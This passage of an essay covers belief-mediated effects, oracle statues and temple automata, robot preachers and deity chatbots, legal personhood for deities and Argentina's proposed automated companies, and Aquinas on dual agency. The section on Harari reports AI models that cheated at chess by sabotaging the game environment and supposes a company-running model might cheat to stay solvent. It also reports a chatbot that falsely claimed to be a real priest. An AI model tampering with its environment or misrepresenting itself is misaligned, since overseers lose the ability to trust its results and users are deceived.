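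The extra gifts would not appear in either case if nobody believed. This test is meant to find that out, so the pair in the list is the right one to use, and it counts these gifts as belief-mediated. Someone deciding whether to close the shrine would also want to know whether the gifts would continue without it. Older methods may miss the difference. The *Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects* warns that traditional approaches to mediation assume that the cause and the mediator do not interact.

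### When believers differ from everyone else

The shrine calculation applied the unbelievers' rate of giving to believers, as if the two groups differed only in belief, but they may differ in other ways. Suppose the guide tells the legend during a candlelit procession, and the 60% who come to believe it are people who are easily moved by ceremonies. Suppose also that 30% of them would have left a gift after the procession even without believing the legend, compared with 10% of the others.

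The average without belief would then be 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.22, and the true direct and indirect effects would each be 0.12. But the investigator would see the same figures as before. Half the believers give, as do a tenth of the others and a tenth of those who never heard the legend, so the calculation gives a direct effect of zero.

Deciding at random who hears the legend would make the total effect of 0.24 trustworthy but, as with Princess Alice, it would not decide who believes. According to *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (2016), researchers must account for anything that affects both hearing the legend and giving, both hearing it and believing it, or both believing it and giving. Random assignment takes care of all of these except the traits that affect both belief and giving. The investigator has to measure those traits,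 for example by asking visitors beforehand how they feel about ceremonies, and then compare believers with unbelievers who answered alike.

Researchers need the paper's remaining assumption because Y(1,M(0)) combines two situations that cannot both happen. Take a boy whose parents tell him about Santa, but who might have heard about Santa at school anyway. To find the direct effect of their telling him, a researcher would need to know how he would behave if they told him but he believed only as much as he would have if they had said nothing. His parents cannot both tell him and say nothing in the same December. Robins and colleagues call such a quantity "cross-world" because no single experiment can produce it. Researchers therefore have to assume that, among similar children, what a child would have believed without being told is unrelated to how he would behave if told.

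The two invented cases avoid this problem because nobody holds the belief when the figure is absent, which makes M(0) zero for everyone. The researcher only needs to keep the figure in place and set belief to zero, without guessing what each person would have believed without it. Believers may still differ from nonbelievers in other ways.

### When belief cannot change by itself

In practice, it is hard to set belief to zero without changing something else. The shop could try by showing every customer a notice that they are talking to software. Customers who read it might stop thinking that the persona is a person, but they might also expect less of it and give up sooner. If refunds then fell to 25%, the shop could not tell how much of the fall came from the lost belief. The notice would also have affected refunds without going through the belief, like the attention that cured the patients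 in the drug example.

The shrine is a harder case because belief may keep the legend going. If last year's believers pay the guide, then once all the visitors stop believing, there will soon be nobody to tell the legend. The figure might therefore be present without belief for only a season. The investigator can still study this situation, but has to specify the time of each variable: this morning's telling, the belief it produces, and the gift that follows in the afternoon. Results for one afternoon's gifts don't show what would happen to the shrine over a generation without believers.

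Robins and colleagues propose splitting the cause into parts instead of setting the mediator directly. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) illustrates the idea with a cigarette, divided into its nicotine and everything else. If the two parts affect the heart by different routes, researchers can compare people who get one part without the other.

The refund persona has a name, a human manner and a payment tool. The shop could try a third version with the same tool but no name and a plainly mechanical manner. If 30% of customers given this version got refunds, replacing the web form with the plain agent would account for 20 percentage points of the increase, and adding the name and manner would account for the other 5. The shop could get this result by assigning customers to versions at random, without asking what they believed.

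But it would not always show how much of the effect passed through belief. A friendly manner might lead customers to describe the fault in more detail. Writing at length to something that answers warmly could make them more likely to think it was a person, and the extra detail could make a refund more likely. *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect, and interventional indirect effect*, a 2025 paper, argues that splitting the cause no longer isolates the effect through the mediator (here, belief) when the cause also changes something else that affects both the mediator and the outcome. The shop would still learn that the name and manner led to five more refunds per hundred customers, but not how many of the five came from customers mistaking software for a person and how many from the extra detail.

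## Finding the people behind talking statues, temple automata and robot deities

A shop can test what its refund persona's name contributes by running the persona without it. Historians can't run that test on a statue that last gave an oracle two thousand years ago, but they can still ask what moved it, who chose its words and whether the people watching knew. The same questions apply to a robot preacher or a chatbot that answers as Krishna.

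### Gods carried on shoulders

At Egyptian festivals from about 1500 BC, priests carried the god's statue out of the temple on their shoulders, in a shrine on a model boat. People asked the god questions along the way. They took the answer as yes if the boat dipped or moved forward, and as no if it backed away. A petitioner could also lay out two written statements and see which one the boat approached.

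A papyrus in the British Museum describes a guard who had some clothes stolen. He read out his neighbours' names to a statue of a local form of the god Amun, and it nodded at a farmer's name. The farmer denied the theft and took the question to another local Amun, which also picked him, and he eventually confessed.

The petitioner supplied all the words here, and the bearers supplied the movement. Who made the choice is less clear. The bearers may have had a suspect in mind, but a deliberate lie would have required them to agree on it, or one of them to steer the rest. They may instead have steered the heavy shrine unknowingly, as people using a Ouija board push the pointer and feel it pulling their fingers. The bearers would then have convicted the farmer because villagers suspected him, although no bearer would remember deciding anything.

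Everyone could see the bearers carrying the statue, so worshippers must have thought that the god was directing the bearers' movements. Some other Egyptian statues may have had a priest hidden inside to speak or move an arm, which would have worked only if the audience didn't know.

### Doors that opened when a fire was lit

Hero of Alexandria, an engineer of the first century AD, described a machine that dispensed holy water for a coin and a small shrine whose doors opened when someone lit a fire on its altar. The shrine works like this:

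1. A priest lights a fire on a hollow, airtight altar, and the air inside expands.
2. The air pushes down a pipe into a sealed sphere under the floor, which is partly full of water.
3. The pressure drives water out of the sphere through a bent tube and into a hanging bucket.
4. The bucket grows heavier and sinks. It pulls on ropes wound around two posts, which are the doors' pivots extended below the floor, and the doors swing open.
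5. When the fire dies, the air cools and contracts and draws the water back into the sphere. A counterweight then turns the posts the other way and closes the doors.

Heating air from 20°C to 80°C at constant pressure makes it expand by about a fifth. An altar containing 50 litres of air could therefore push up to ten litres of water into a bucket, and that water's weight, ten kilograms, would turn light, well-balanced doors. Hero's book shows that he had the design, but not that any temple used it.

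The fire opens the doors whatever anyone believes, so their opening is a direct effect. If a worshipper then leaves a gift because she thinks a god opened them, the gift is belief-mediated. So even when a machine moves by itself, the effect its owner wants may depend on someone's belief.

### A snake with a speaking tube

The satirist Lucian describes a plain fraud by Alexander of Abonoteichos, who founded an oracle on the Black Sea coast in the second century AD. Alexander exhibited a large tame snake as the god Glycon. He kept its real head under his arm and showed visitors a linen one with a human-looking face, whose mouth opened and closed when he pulled horsehairs. The room was dim and the crowd had to keep moving.

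Visitors usually submitted questions on sealed scrolls. According to Lucian, Alexander loosened the seals with a hot needle, read the questions, resealed the scrolls and returned them with answers. For rich clients, an assistant outside the room made the snake seem to speak by talking into a tube of cranes' windpipes that ran to its linen head.

Alexander chose the words and the assistant spoke them, without the clients knowing. The consequences could be large. Lucian says that an oracle from Glycon promised the Romans victory if they threw two lions into the Danube. They did so, but the lions swam to the far bank, where the enemy clubbed them to death. The Romans soon lost about twenty thousand men. Alexander explained that the god had foretold a victory without saying whose.

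Lucian hated Alexander and claimed Alexander had tried to have him killed, so he is a poor witness to the details. Coins and a surviving statue confirm that people worshipped Glycon, but not Lucian's account of the windpipes.

The Rood of Grace, a crucifix at Boxley Abbey in Kent, is harder to judge. Its figure of Christ could move its eyes and lower lip. In 1538, while Henry VIII's government was closing the monasteries, an official named Geoffrey Chamber looked inside and reported old wire and rotten sticks in the back. He showed them to people in Maidstone on market day. In London, a bishop preached against the figure, and the crowd there then broke it up.

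Chamber presented this as the exposure of a fraud. The abbot and monks said they had known nothing about the mechanism. They might have said so even if they were guilty, but the rotten sticks make their denial more believable because they suggest that nobody had worked the figure for some time. Churches also used jointed figures of Christ openly in Easter ceremonies, so earlier pilgrims may have known they were watching something like a puppet and been moved by it anyway. We can learn how the figure moved from the wires Chamber described, but not what the monks had told the pilgrims.

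### Wonder with the machinery in view

Greek audiences certainly saw some of their sacred machinery. Athenian tragedies often ended with a god arriving on a crane that swung the actor over the stage, which is the origin of the phrase *deus ex machina*, "god from the machine". In *Technologies of the Marvellous in Ancient Greek Religion*, Bur (2025) disputes the common view that religion and technology are incompatible, with the crane among her main examples. She argues that seeing the crane helped the scene work, because spectators recognised the god's arrival together with the machinery that produced it.

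In Aristophanes' comedy *Peace*, a character flying to heaven on a giant dung beetle begs the crane operator to be careful. The scene is funny because he draws attention to the man at the ropes. Tatiana Bur finds that wonder and mechanical skill supported each other in processions. The history podcast SHWEP's reading list for *Tatiana Bur on Living Statues, Then and Now* (2021) includes the historian Polybius's account of a giant mechanical snail of 308 BC that left a trail of slime. Its makers are very unlikely to have expected Athenians to think it was real.

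Her evidence comes largely from plays, poems and engineering texts, written by people who knew more about machines than most people at a festival. It can show that spectators could know about the crane and still feel awe, but not how many felt it. That still refutes the assumption that a priest with a machine must have been deceiving someone. A useful test for fraud is whether explaining the device would ruin its effect. Alexander would have lost his clients by explaining his, but a tragedian would have lost nothing, since the audience could already see the crane.

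### What worshippers thought was inside

Many worshippers had their own theories about how a manufactured object could act, and these theories gave its human makers a part. The *Asclepius*, a dialogue attributed to the legendary sage Hermes Trismegistus, describes "statues ensouled and conscious" that predict the future and make people ill or cure them. In the passages that SHWEP quotes, Hermes explains that people make such gods from a mixture of plants, stones and spices with a natural divine power, then use sacrifices and hymns to persuade the heavenly ingredient to stay.

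Someone who held this theory would not necessarily have been disturbed to find a mechanism in such a statue. In 1589 the Venetian writer Fabio Paolini compared the statues in the *Asclepius* to Hero's automata. The historian Frances Yates denied that he was debunking the statues, because he also thought that nobody could make hard materials move without help from the soul of the world, which he credited with the invention of clocks.

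Egyptian priests performed a rite called the opening of the mouth on statues as well as mummies. They touched the statue's mouth with an adze and other tools so that it could breathe, eat and speak, and so receive offerings. A similar rite in Mesopotamia also denied that craftsmen had made the god. Priests bound the craftsmen's hands and pretended to cut them off with a wooden blade, and the craftsmen swore that a god of their craft had made the statue instead.

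In the Hindu rite of *prana pratishtha*, "establishing the breath", a priest invites the deity into an image, and often someone opens or paints its eyes. Worshippers then bathe, dress and feed it as they would an honoured guest, and Indian courts can treat the deity as a legal person. At some festivals, the priest later asks the deity to leave, and worshippers put the clay image into a river, believing the deity is no longer in it.

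In all these accounts, people make the body and a god comes to live in it or act through it, so pointing out the sculptor, or the wires at Boxley, is not an objection to them.

### Idols as secondary agents

In *Art and Agency* (1998), the British anthropologist Alfred Gell tried to explain what idols do without deciding whether gods exist. He distinguished primary agents, who have intentions and start things happening, from secondary agents, the objects through which primary agents act on others. One of his examples is the landmine. A soldier lays it and leaves, and it later kills somebody he has never met. Gell thought it misleading to call the mine a mere tool, because without it the soldier could not have been that kind of agent.

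An idol is a secondary agent too. People infer that someone's intentions lie behind it, perhaps those of the sculptor, the patron who paid for it or the god it represents, and they respond to those intentions. Worshippers feed the idol, consult it and treat later events as its replies, which gives it a place in their social life like that of a person. They can do this without thinking that the stone is alive in the way an animal is.

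Gell's account is good for tracing an object back to the people behind it, but it groups together very different effects. The mine and the idol are both secondary agents. The mine kills a passer-by who has no idea it is there, while the idol heals a quarrel only if the people quarrelling care what it stands for. Anyone using Gell's term therefore still has to ask whether an effect is direct or belief-mediated.

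### Robot preachers

In 2019 Kodaiji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto, introduced Mindar, a robot in the form of Kannon, the bodhisattva of mercy. The temple's priests regard it as an incarnation of her. *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (Jackson, Yam and colleagues, 2023) describes a 25-minute sermon on the Heart Sutra that Mindar delivered in the same words every time, turning its head and torso toward different parts of the room. At the time of the study, Mindar was closer to one of Hero's devices than to a chatbot, because motors moved it and people had chosen every word in advance.

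The researchers wanted to know whether such a robot could keep people committed to a religion. They expected it to fail because a robot gives up nothing for what it preaches, unlike a celibate priest or parents who put effort into keeping up the Santa story. At Kodaiji they surveyed 398 visitors who had just heard either Mindar or a human preacher, gave each of them 1,000 yen (about $8), and let them donate any part of it to the temple. On a scale from 1 to 5, visitors rated the robot's credibility at 3.12 and the human's at 3.51. After the robot's sermon, 68% donated something, compared with 80% after the human's.

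Visitors chose which building to enter, and only 39% of Mindar's audience believed in God, compared with 62% of the human preacher's. The two sermons also differed. Jackson and colleagues still found a gap in donations after controlling for religious beliefs and earlier gifts, but those controls could not account for the difference in sermons. They also found that the robot discouraged giving mainly among people who thought highly of human preachers, and made no significant difference among those who did not.

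Their next study, at a Taoist temple in Singapore, fixed both problems. A robot and a human gave the same sermon from the *Tao Te Ching* on different days, in random order. The 239 visitors rated the robot 1.15 points less credible than the human, and they rated the temple 0.80 points lower on robot days. Donations were also about 27% lower on those days, based on the coefficient in the researchers' model, and fewer visitors agreed to hand out flyers.

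The lower rating for the temple suggests that visitors looked past the robot to the people who had put it there. Jackson and colleagues had anticipated that someone might see the robot as the temple's instrument, like a laptop playing a recording.

The Singapore result is less certain than a sample of 239 people suggests. The researchers randomised by day over only two weeks, so a few unusual days could have affected many visitors at once. They also conclude that low credibility explains the lower commitment, but this has the same weakness as the shrine calculation, since people who distrust robots may be less generous anyway. One of the credibility questions was whether the preacher believes its own sermon, and a robot is very unlikely to score well on that.

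In the third study, according to the magazine Cosmos, 274 American Christians read a sermon online that Jackson had written himself. Those who were told that an AI had written it found it less credible than those who were told that a preacher had. Both groups read the same words, so the difference came entirely from what they believed about the author.

### Chatbots that answer as gods

A language model can produce replies that no person has written or read beforehand. For about two months in 2024, an AI Jesus on a screen in the confessional of St Peter's Chapel in Lucerne listened to visitors and answered them aloud. Researchers at a local university built it with a commercial language model. The chapel did not offer it as a sacrament and warned visitors not to disclose personal information. The organisers collected about 900 conversations. About two-thirds of the visitors who filled in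 a questionnaire called the experience spiritual, while others found the answers clichéd. Visitors knew they were talking to a machine, so the chapel passes the test that Alexander fails. The questionnaire covered only people curious enough to enter the booth and willing to answer afterwards, so its results are weak evidence about churchgoers in general.

Kyoto University's BuddhaBot, as announced in 2021, picked its replies from early Buddhist scripture, so people had composed every sentence. A later version added explanations generated by a language model.

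Such additions can go wrong in ways nobody intended. In 2023 several Indian developers released chatbots that answered as Krishna, drawing on the *Bhagavad Gita*, and journalists got some of them to say that killing could be right if it was one's duty. In the poem, Krishna does urge the warrior Arjuna to fight his own relatives, but commentators have argued for centuries about what this means for anyone else, while the chatbots gave an answer to whoever asked.

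In 2024 the American group Catholic Answers launched "Father Justin", a character in priest's clothing. It told users that it was a real priest, went through the motions of absolving one of them, and told another that Gatorade could be used for a baptism in an emergency. Within days the group removed the title and collar and presented it as a lay theologian. The staff had chosen the costume and could remove it, but they had not chosen the remark about Gatorade and probably learned of it when the public did.

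### Idols that can speak

The Catholic Church's oldest objection to idols is that people make them and then bow to them. The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a note that Pope Francis approved, applies this to AI. It defines idolatry as substituting a human artifact for God, and warns that AI may be more seductive than older idols because, unlike the idols in Psalm 115 that "have mouths but do not speak", it can speak, or at least gives the illusion of speaking. The note adds that people design AI, write the material it is trained on, prompt it and keep it running, and concludes that anyone who worships AI is really worshipping humanity.

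The note also quotes the Book of Wisdom, which says that no man can form a god like himself and that the maker is better than his idol because he has lived and it never has. The *Asclepius* takes nearly the opposite view, counting the making of gods among humanity's greatest powers. Both texts agree that people make the statue, but they disagree about whether anything divine can inhabit it.

The warning fits someone who puts AI in God's place better than it fits most visitors to the Lucerne chapel. A Christian may ask an AI Jesus for advice as she might read an imagined dialogue with Christ, without worshipping the software. "Humanity" is also too broad an answer if we want to know who is responsible for a particular reply. Elsewhere the Vatican is more exact, insisting that only human persons can be morally responsible and that it is unworthy of them to pass responsibility to a machine.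 The *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), a more authoritative kind of document, has since taken up the protection of the human person in the age of AI. It is dated 15 May 2026, 135 years after Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, the encyclical on the rights of workers.

### When no priest has written the reply

Oracles without a speaker are much older than computers. In Roman times, several towns in what is now southern Turkey had pillars inscribed with answers from the gods. A visitor threw five knucklebones, each of which could land on 1, 3, 4 or 6, and looked up the result. Somebody had written an answer for each of the 56 possible combinations, and the throw determined at random which one the visitor got.

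Knucklebones are uneven. If the 3 and the 4 each come up about 40% of the time and the 1 and the 6 about 10%, five bones will show three 3s and two 4s about once in ten throws, but five 1s only once in 100,000. The author could therefore make bad news common or rare by choosing which throws carried it. Filing down a bone would change the odds again. Bur discusses such altered bones and suggests that they matched the Greek idea that gods intervened within limits people had set, but never quite predictably.

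People still influence how likely a deity chatbot is to give each answer, but nobody has written the list of answers. The model's makers choose the training text and adjust the model, the app's developer tells it to speak as Krishna, and the worshipper's question also affects the reply. At each step the model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the software usually picks one partly at random. Suppose a woman who asks whether to leave her husband has a 70% chance of being told to leave and a 30% chance of being told to stay. If a hundred women ask the same question, about thirty will be told to stay, but the developer has not decided which thirty and may never find out.

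This makes deception harder to establish. Alexander knew what the snake was going to say, but a developer who claims that Krishna himself is answering can't have planned a lie in each reply, even though the claim deceives people about the speaker. A chatbot is also harder to investigate. Chamber could open the back of the Rood and see the wires, but someone who inspects a chatbot finds the developer's instructions and billions of numbers, and has to ask it the same question many times to learn what it tends to answer.

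How the reply affects the world has changed much less. The chatbot depends on the woman to act on its advice, whoever she thinks gave it, just as Glycon depended on soldiers to throw the lions in.

Radanliev (2026) argues in *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* that designers and institutions remain responsible for what they delegate to an AI system, even when it is too opaque for them to follow. He compares AI with Talos, the bronze guardian of Greek myth, and the golem, the clay protector of Jewish folklore. For each, he asks what authority its makers gave it, how they could stop it and where it failed.

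This is a claim about who ought to answer for the reply, and it can be right even if nobody chose the words. It is easy to apply to Glycon, where one man owned the snake, wrote the answers and took the money. It is harder to apply to the woman's Krishna, which may have used one company's model in another company's app, on the website of a temple that built neither. All three influenced how likely the reply was, and each can say that the others had more influence.

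## Who decides for a deity, a company or an AI in law

Indian law treats a temple's deity as a juristic person, meaning a non-human entity that holds rights and duties in its own name. A Krishna in an Indian temple can therefore own the land under the temple, owe tax on the rents and sue a tenant. The chatbot that answered the woman as Krishna can't own anything or appear in court.

The deity cannot sign a lease or instruct a lawyer, so a human manager called a shebait does so for it. Shebaits often inherit the position from the temple's founder. They control the deity's property but may not treat it as their own. They may sell or mortgage it only when doing so is necessary for the worship or benefits the estate.

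### An idol's will and its guardian

Members of a Calcutta family took turns worshipping their household idol, and one of them claimed the right to move it to his own house for his turn. The dispute reached the Privy Council in London, then the highest court of appeal for India. In *Pramatha Nath Mullick v Pradyumna Kumar Mullick* (1925), the judges treated the idol as a "juristic entity" that could sue and be sued, rather than as a piece of furniture. They compared its manager to the guardian of a child who has inherited an estate.

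They also wrote that "the will of the idol in regard to location must be respected", and that its guardian would express that will. In practice, the idol's will was whatever a conscientious guardian would decide on its behalf. Because the guardians in this case were the people quarrelling, the judges sent it back so that a disinterested "next friend", someone who conducts a case for a party unable to do so, could speak for the idol.

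Sometimes the manager wrongs the deity. In *Bishwanath v Sri Thakur Radha Ballabhji* (1967), a manager had sold a deity's property, and a worshipper sued in the deity's name to get it back. India's Supreme Court allowed the suit. Otherwise the deity would have depended on the manager to challenge his own sale.

### What the Ayodhya judgment recognised

Many Hindus believe that the god Ram was born at a site in Ayodhya, in northern India, where a mosque stood until a crowd destroyed it in 1992. In 1989 a retired judge, Deoki Nandan Agarwal, sued for the site as next friend of two plaintiffs: the deity Ram Lalla, who is Ram as a child, and the birthplace itself. Two other men later took over from Agarwal, so three people had spoken for the same deity by the time the Supreme Court decided *M Siddiq v Mahant Suresh Das* in 2019.

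The Nirmohi Akhara, a monastic order, argued that it was the deity's shebait and that only it could sue for the deity. The court found that the order had not proved it was the shebait. Without a recognised shebait, a worshipper acting in good faith could sue for the deity, and the court could examine his fitness if anyone challenged it.

The judges accepted Ram Lalla as a juristic person, a status they explained as a way to protect religious gifts. A donor who gives land for worship wants the worship to continue, but the heirs may later want the land. Courts therefore treat the gift's religious purpose as the owner and the idol as the visible form of that purpose. The judges said they were not giving legal personality to the Supreme Being, who is everywhere and so has no boundary where one owner ends and another begins. In an earlier tax case, *Yogendra Nath Naskar v Commissioner of Income-Tax*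 (1969), the Supreme Court had also rejected the idea that an image becomes a legal person when priests perform the rite that installs the deity in it.

The court refused to recognise the birthplace as a person. If land could become a person because worshippers revered it, their belief would defeat anyone else's claim to own it. The judges said they could not decide ownership on faith, and relied on evidence of who had used and possessed the site. They awarded the site for a temple, to be managed by a trust the government would set up, and ordered that Muslims receive five acres elsewhere for a mosque.

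A deity's legal rights are also limited. In the 2018 case about the Sabarimala temple, which excluded women aged roughly 10 to 50, a lawyer argued that its celibate deity had constitutional rights. Justice Chandrachud answered that having rights as a juristic person under ordinary law did not give a deity constitutional rights.

None of this requires a judge to believe in Ram. A judge who does believe can think that Ram guides his shebaits, but the court still needs to know which person may sign legal documents for him.

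### How a company decides

A company can't sign papers either. Its directors make the main decisions and leave the rest to employees. The law treats some of these people's acts and knowledge as the company's. In *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia v Securities Commission* (1995), another Privy Council case, two investment managers had used their company's authority to buy a large stake in a New Zealand firm. They did not tell the board or give the legally required public notice. The company argued that it had not known about the stake. Lord Hoffmann said the court had to decide whose knowledge counted as the company's under the disclosure rule, and that here it was the knowledge of the manager who had bought the shares.

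He called such principles rules of attribution. They also describe the shebait's position well, although a shebait may sincerely claim to convey the deity's own wishes, and a director makes no such claim about the company. Shareholders can vote out a bad director, but a deity can't dismiss a bad shebait, so worshippers and courts have to step in.

### Argentina's automated companies

Under these rules, humans have so far made the final decisions. In early June 2026, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed "non-human corporations" in the Financial Times. According to A24's *En una columna del Financial Times, Javier Milei defendió el desarrollo*, AI agents or robots would run these companies, which would have legal personality and limited liability. Human shareholders would be optional.

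The government's draft companies law (Poder Ejecutivo Nacional, *Ley General de Sociedades*, 2026) is less radical. Under Article 14, a company of any existing type counts as "automated" if it does its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other human resources for its ordinary operation. It must say so in its statutes and include "Automatizada" in its name. If its software harms someone, the company pays out of its own assets.

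Under Article 14, the legal person is the company, just as it would be if the company had employees. The software has no legal personality, although news reports often describe this as legal personality for AI. The article does not specify who directs the company. Elsewhere, the Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's draft bill puts a board of one or more directors in charge of a share company. It also creates a legal form for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose rules run as code on a shared digital ledger, and requires them to have human administrators.

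Whether Milei's promise about shareholders is met depends partly on whether one counts indirect owners. Article 1 requires one or more persons to found a company and contribute to it, but these can be legal persons. A woman could found company A, which could then found company B. Company B would have no human shareholder, although she would still own all of it through A.

Congress has yet to pass the bill, which the government sent it on 29 May. Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation, defended it to senators in June, saying there was no reason to think such companies would be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). The bill stalled until senators resumed the committee debate on 11 August (Ybarra, 2026, *Senado*). It was still in committee on 27 September, when Pessarini reported experts' objections to it for the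 news agency EFE (*Milei y su plan de crear un «laboratorio de impunidad artificial»*).

### The case for the plan

Milei argues mainly from history. In the column, quoted in Ámbito's *Javier Milei impulsa proyecto para crear empresas sin trabajadores y expertos advierten*, he credits the Dutch East India Company, founded in 1602, with introducing limited liability and setting capitalism in motion. People invest more readily in a risky voyage if they can lose only what they put in. He wants Buenos Aires to be for AI what Amsterdam was for sailing ships, and he thinks early regulation would hold back a technology that nobody yet understands well.

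The government also argues, reasonably, that new kinds of organisation might otherwise operate in a legal grey area. Someone cheated by a trading program with no registered owner may have nobody to sue, but an automated company would have a name, an address for legal notices and some assets.

Those assets might be very small. If the company holds $10,000 and its software does $2 million of damage, the victims can recover half a percent of their losses. The academic proposal behind the bill, by the technology executive Emiliano Kargieman, addresses this with insurance, oversight bodies, an off switch and a human committee that shares liability. The AI specialist Maximiliano Firtman told Pessarini that the bill specifies none of these.

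Victims might still be able to hold the owners liable. Article 3 of the draft lets a court disregard a company's separate personality when someone uses it to break the law or frustrate other people's rights, and the victims need not prove fraudulent intent. However, the article requires courts to apply this exception narrowly. An owner whose software unexpectedly caused harm could argue that she had not used the company improperly.

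The Cámara de Diputados de la Nación's competing bill, *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, would also allow automated companies but includes provisions on identifying their real owners and keeping humans responsible.

### Harari's objection

The historian Yuval Noah Harari, who argues that AI is a new kind of agent in human society, answered Milei in the Financial Times. In the Italian translation, *Se l'intelligenza artificiale guida le aziende* (Harari, 2026), he agrees that limited liability was one of history's great inventions and that non-human companies might create enormous wealth. But he objects that legal personality would also let AI own property, hire people, sue them and donate to political campaigns with no human involved.

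Harari's main concern is deterrence. Executives want their companies to succeed, but they care more about staying out of prison. Software can't go to prison, and he doubts that any other penalty would restrain it. He cites research by the non-profit Palisade Research in which AI models losing to a strong chess program often cheated by sabotaging the game environment. He fears that an AI facing bankruptcy, which he compares to death, would treat a country's laws the same way.

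Harari also draws a different lesson from the Dutch East India Company, warning that Milei may get another Batavia instead of the new Amsterdam he hopes for. In 1619 the company burned down Jayakarta, now Jakarta, and built Batavia in its place as the capital of an empire that it ran for its shareholders.

The argument about prison applies best to a company that nobody supervises. Prosecutors can charge an owner who tells the software to defraud customers. Their task is harder if nobody gave that instruction. The lawyer Pablo Serdán, whom Pessarini interviewed, asks how a court could establish intent when algorithms have no will.

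The comparison between bankruptcy and death is less convincing, because bankruptcy would end the company while the model could go on running for its other customers. But the danger doesn't depend on fear of death. A model instructed to keep a company solvent might cheat, as the chess players did, because cheating is a way to complete the task.

### American states that rule out AI personhood

Some US states have instead passed laws denying AI legal personhood. Idaho's 2022 law also denies it to environmental elements, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. Utah's 2024 law forbids government bodies to recognise various things as legal persons, including AI, bodies of water, plants and the weather. Legislators evidently had in mind campaigns for the rights of rivers and animals as well as AI.

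These laws stop an AI from owning a bank account, but they do not by themselves stop a company from letting an AI decide how to spend its money. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that existing American law might allow someone to found a limited liability company, bind it by agreement to follow a program's decisions, and then withdraw, leaving no human members. Other lawyers doubt this would work, partly because many states dissolve a company that goes too long without members. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would address control more directly by also barring AI systems from serving as company directors or managers.

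### Who makes the decisions

Legal personality doesn't show whether something can act, so Ram Lalla's doesn't show that he acts, and Idaho's statute doesn't show that software can't. In 2017 the High Court of the Indian state of Uttarakhand declared the Ganges a legal person and named officials to act for it. The state government appealed, partly because it wanted to know whether flood victims could now sue the river, and the Supreme Court suspended the ruling within months. The Ganges had flooded fields for thousands of years without being a legal person, and it would have kept flooding them if the ruling had stood. The officials would have decided whether to sue a polluter in its name.

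Software can also produce a statement with legal consequences even though it has no legal standing. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), an airline's chatbot had told a bereaved customer that he could claim a reduced fare after travelling, contrary to the airline's policy. A tribunal in British Columbia understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument, held the airline liable for the answer and ordered it to pay, although, as far as the decision shows, no employee had chosen that answer.

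A better test is who makes the decisions that the law attributes to the figure. The shebait normally decides a deity's lease, because a different decision by the shebait would have produced a different lease. An automated company may have more than one decision-maker under this test. Suppose its software makes 2,000 purchases a day and its only director spends an hour approving them. She has 1.8 seconds for each, so she approves them all on paper, but the software has chosen nearly all of them. If she instead reads only the ten largest orders and cancels two, she has decided those ten, and the software has decided the other 1,990 within whatever limits she set.

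## Attributing one act to two agents

When the company director reads the ten largest orders and leaves the other 1,990 to her software, each purchase can be attributed to either her or the software. A single act is harder to divide. When a carpenter saws through a plank, nobody can point to a part of the cut that the saw made without the carpenter. Medieval theologians met this problem everywhere, because they held that God is at work in whatever created things do. When a fire heats a pot of water, for example, they had to explain how the heating could be both God's act and the fire's.

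### The workman and his axe

The Dominican friar Thomas Aquinas took up the question in the 1260s in his *Summa Theologiae*. CCEL's *Whether God works in every agent*, an English text of the article from an online library of Christian classics, opens with three objections. The first is that if God works sufficiently in the fire, the fire adds nothing. The second is that one piece of work can't come from two sources at once. The third is that a maker who gave things their powers at the beginning doesn't need to act again.

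Aquinas grants that two agents of the same order cannot both produce one action, but he thinks a primary and a secondary agent can. The primary agent is God, the source of all being and power, and the secondary agent is a creature. Aquinas's example is a craftsman who uses an axe to make a bed. The axe cuts because it is sharp, and it cuts this piece of wood because the craftsman applies it there. The craftsman may not have made the axe, but Aquinas thinks God gives creatures their powers, keeps those powers in existence and applies them.

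Drawing on a longer treatment by Aquinas, the philosopher Ignacio Silva lists four ways in which one thing can cause another's action (Silva (2016), in *Divine Action and Thomism*):

1. It gives the other thing the power to act.
2. It preserves that power, as a medicine that saves a man's sight makes him see.
3. It applies the power, as someone makes a knife cut by moving it.
4. It uses the other thing as an instrument, to reach an effect beyond that thing's own power.

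An instrumental cause produces an effect when a principal agent moves it. An axe cuts wood by its own sharpness, but it makes a bed only in the hands of someone who knows how to build one. Aquinas thinks creatures are God's instruments whenever they bring anything into being, because only God can give existence by his own power.

Aquinas argues in *Summa Contra Gentiles 3, chaps. 65-70* that the whole effect comes from both the instrument and the principal agent, in different ways. On this view, a bed is entirely the work of the axe and entirely the work of the carpenter. Likewise, when fire heats water, the heating comes entirely from the fire and entirely from God, although God could heat the water without the fire. Aquinas explains that God is generous and wants creatures to resemble their maker by being causes, as well as by existing.

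### Who heats the pot

Aquinas was arguing against people who denied that the fire has any power. On their view, which later writers called occasionalism, God causes the heat directly whenever there is a fire under the pot. According to Silva, the view developed among Muslim theologians between the ninth and twelfth centuries. They wanted to protect God's omnipotence, and they held that God re-creates the universe at every instant, so the fire at one moment cannot affect the water at the next.

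Al-Ghazali gave the classic example around 1095, in *The Incoherence of the Philosophers*. Cotton burns when it touches a flame, but we see only that the burning accompanies the contact, not that the contact causes it. God could let the two touch without any burning. Al-Ghazali considered the objection that a man who left a book at home could then never be sure it had not turned into a boy. He replied that God gives us the knowledge that such things do not happen. Scholars still disagree about whether he was an occasionalist or only thought that the philosophers had failed to refute occasionalism.

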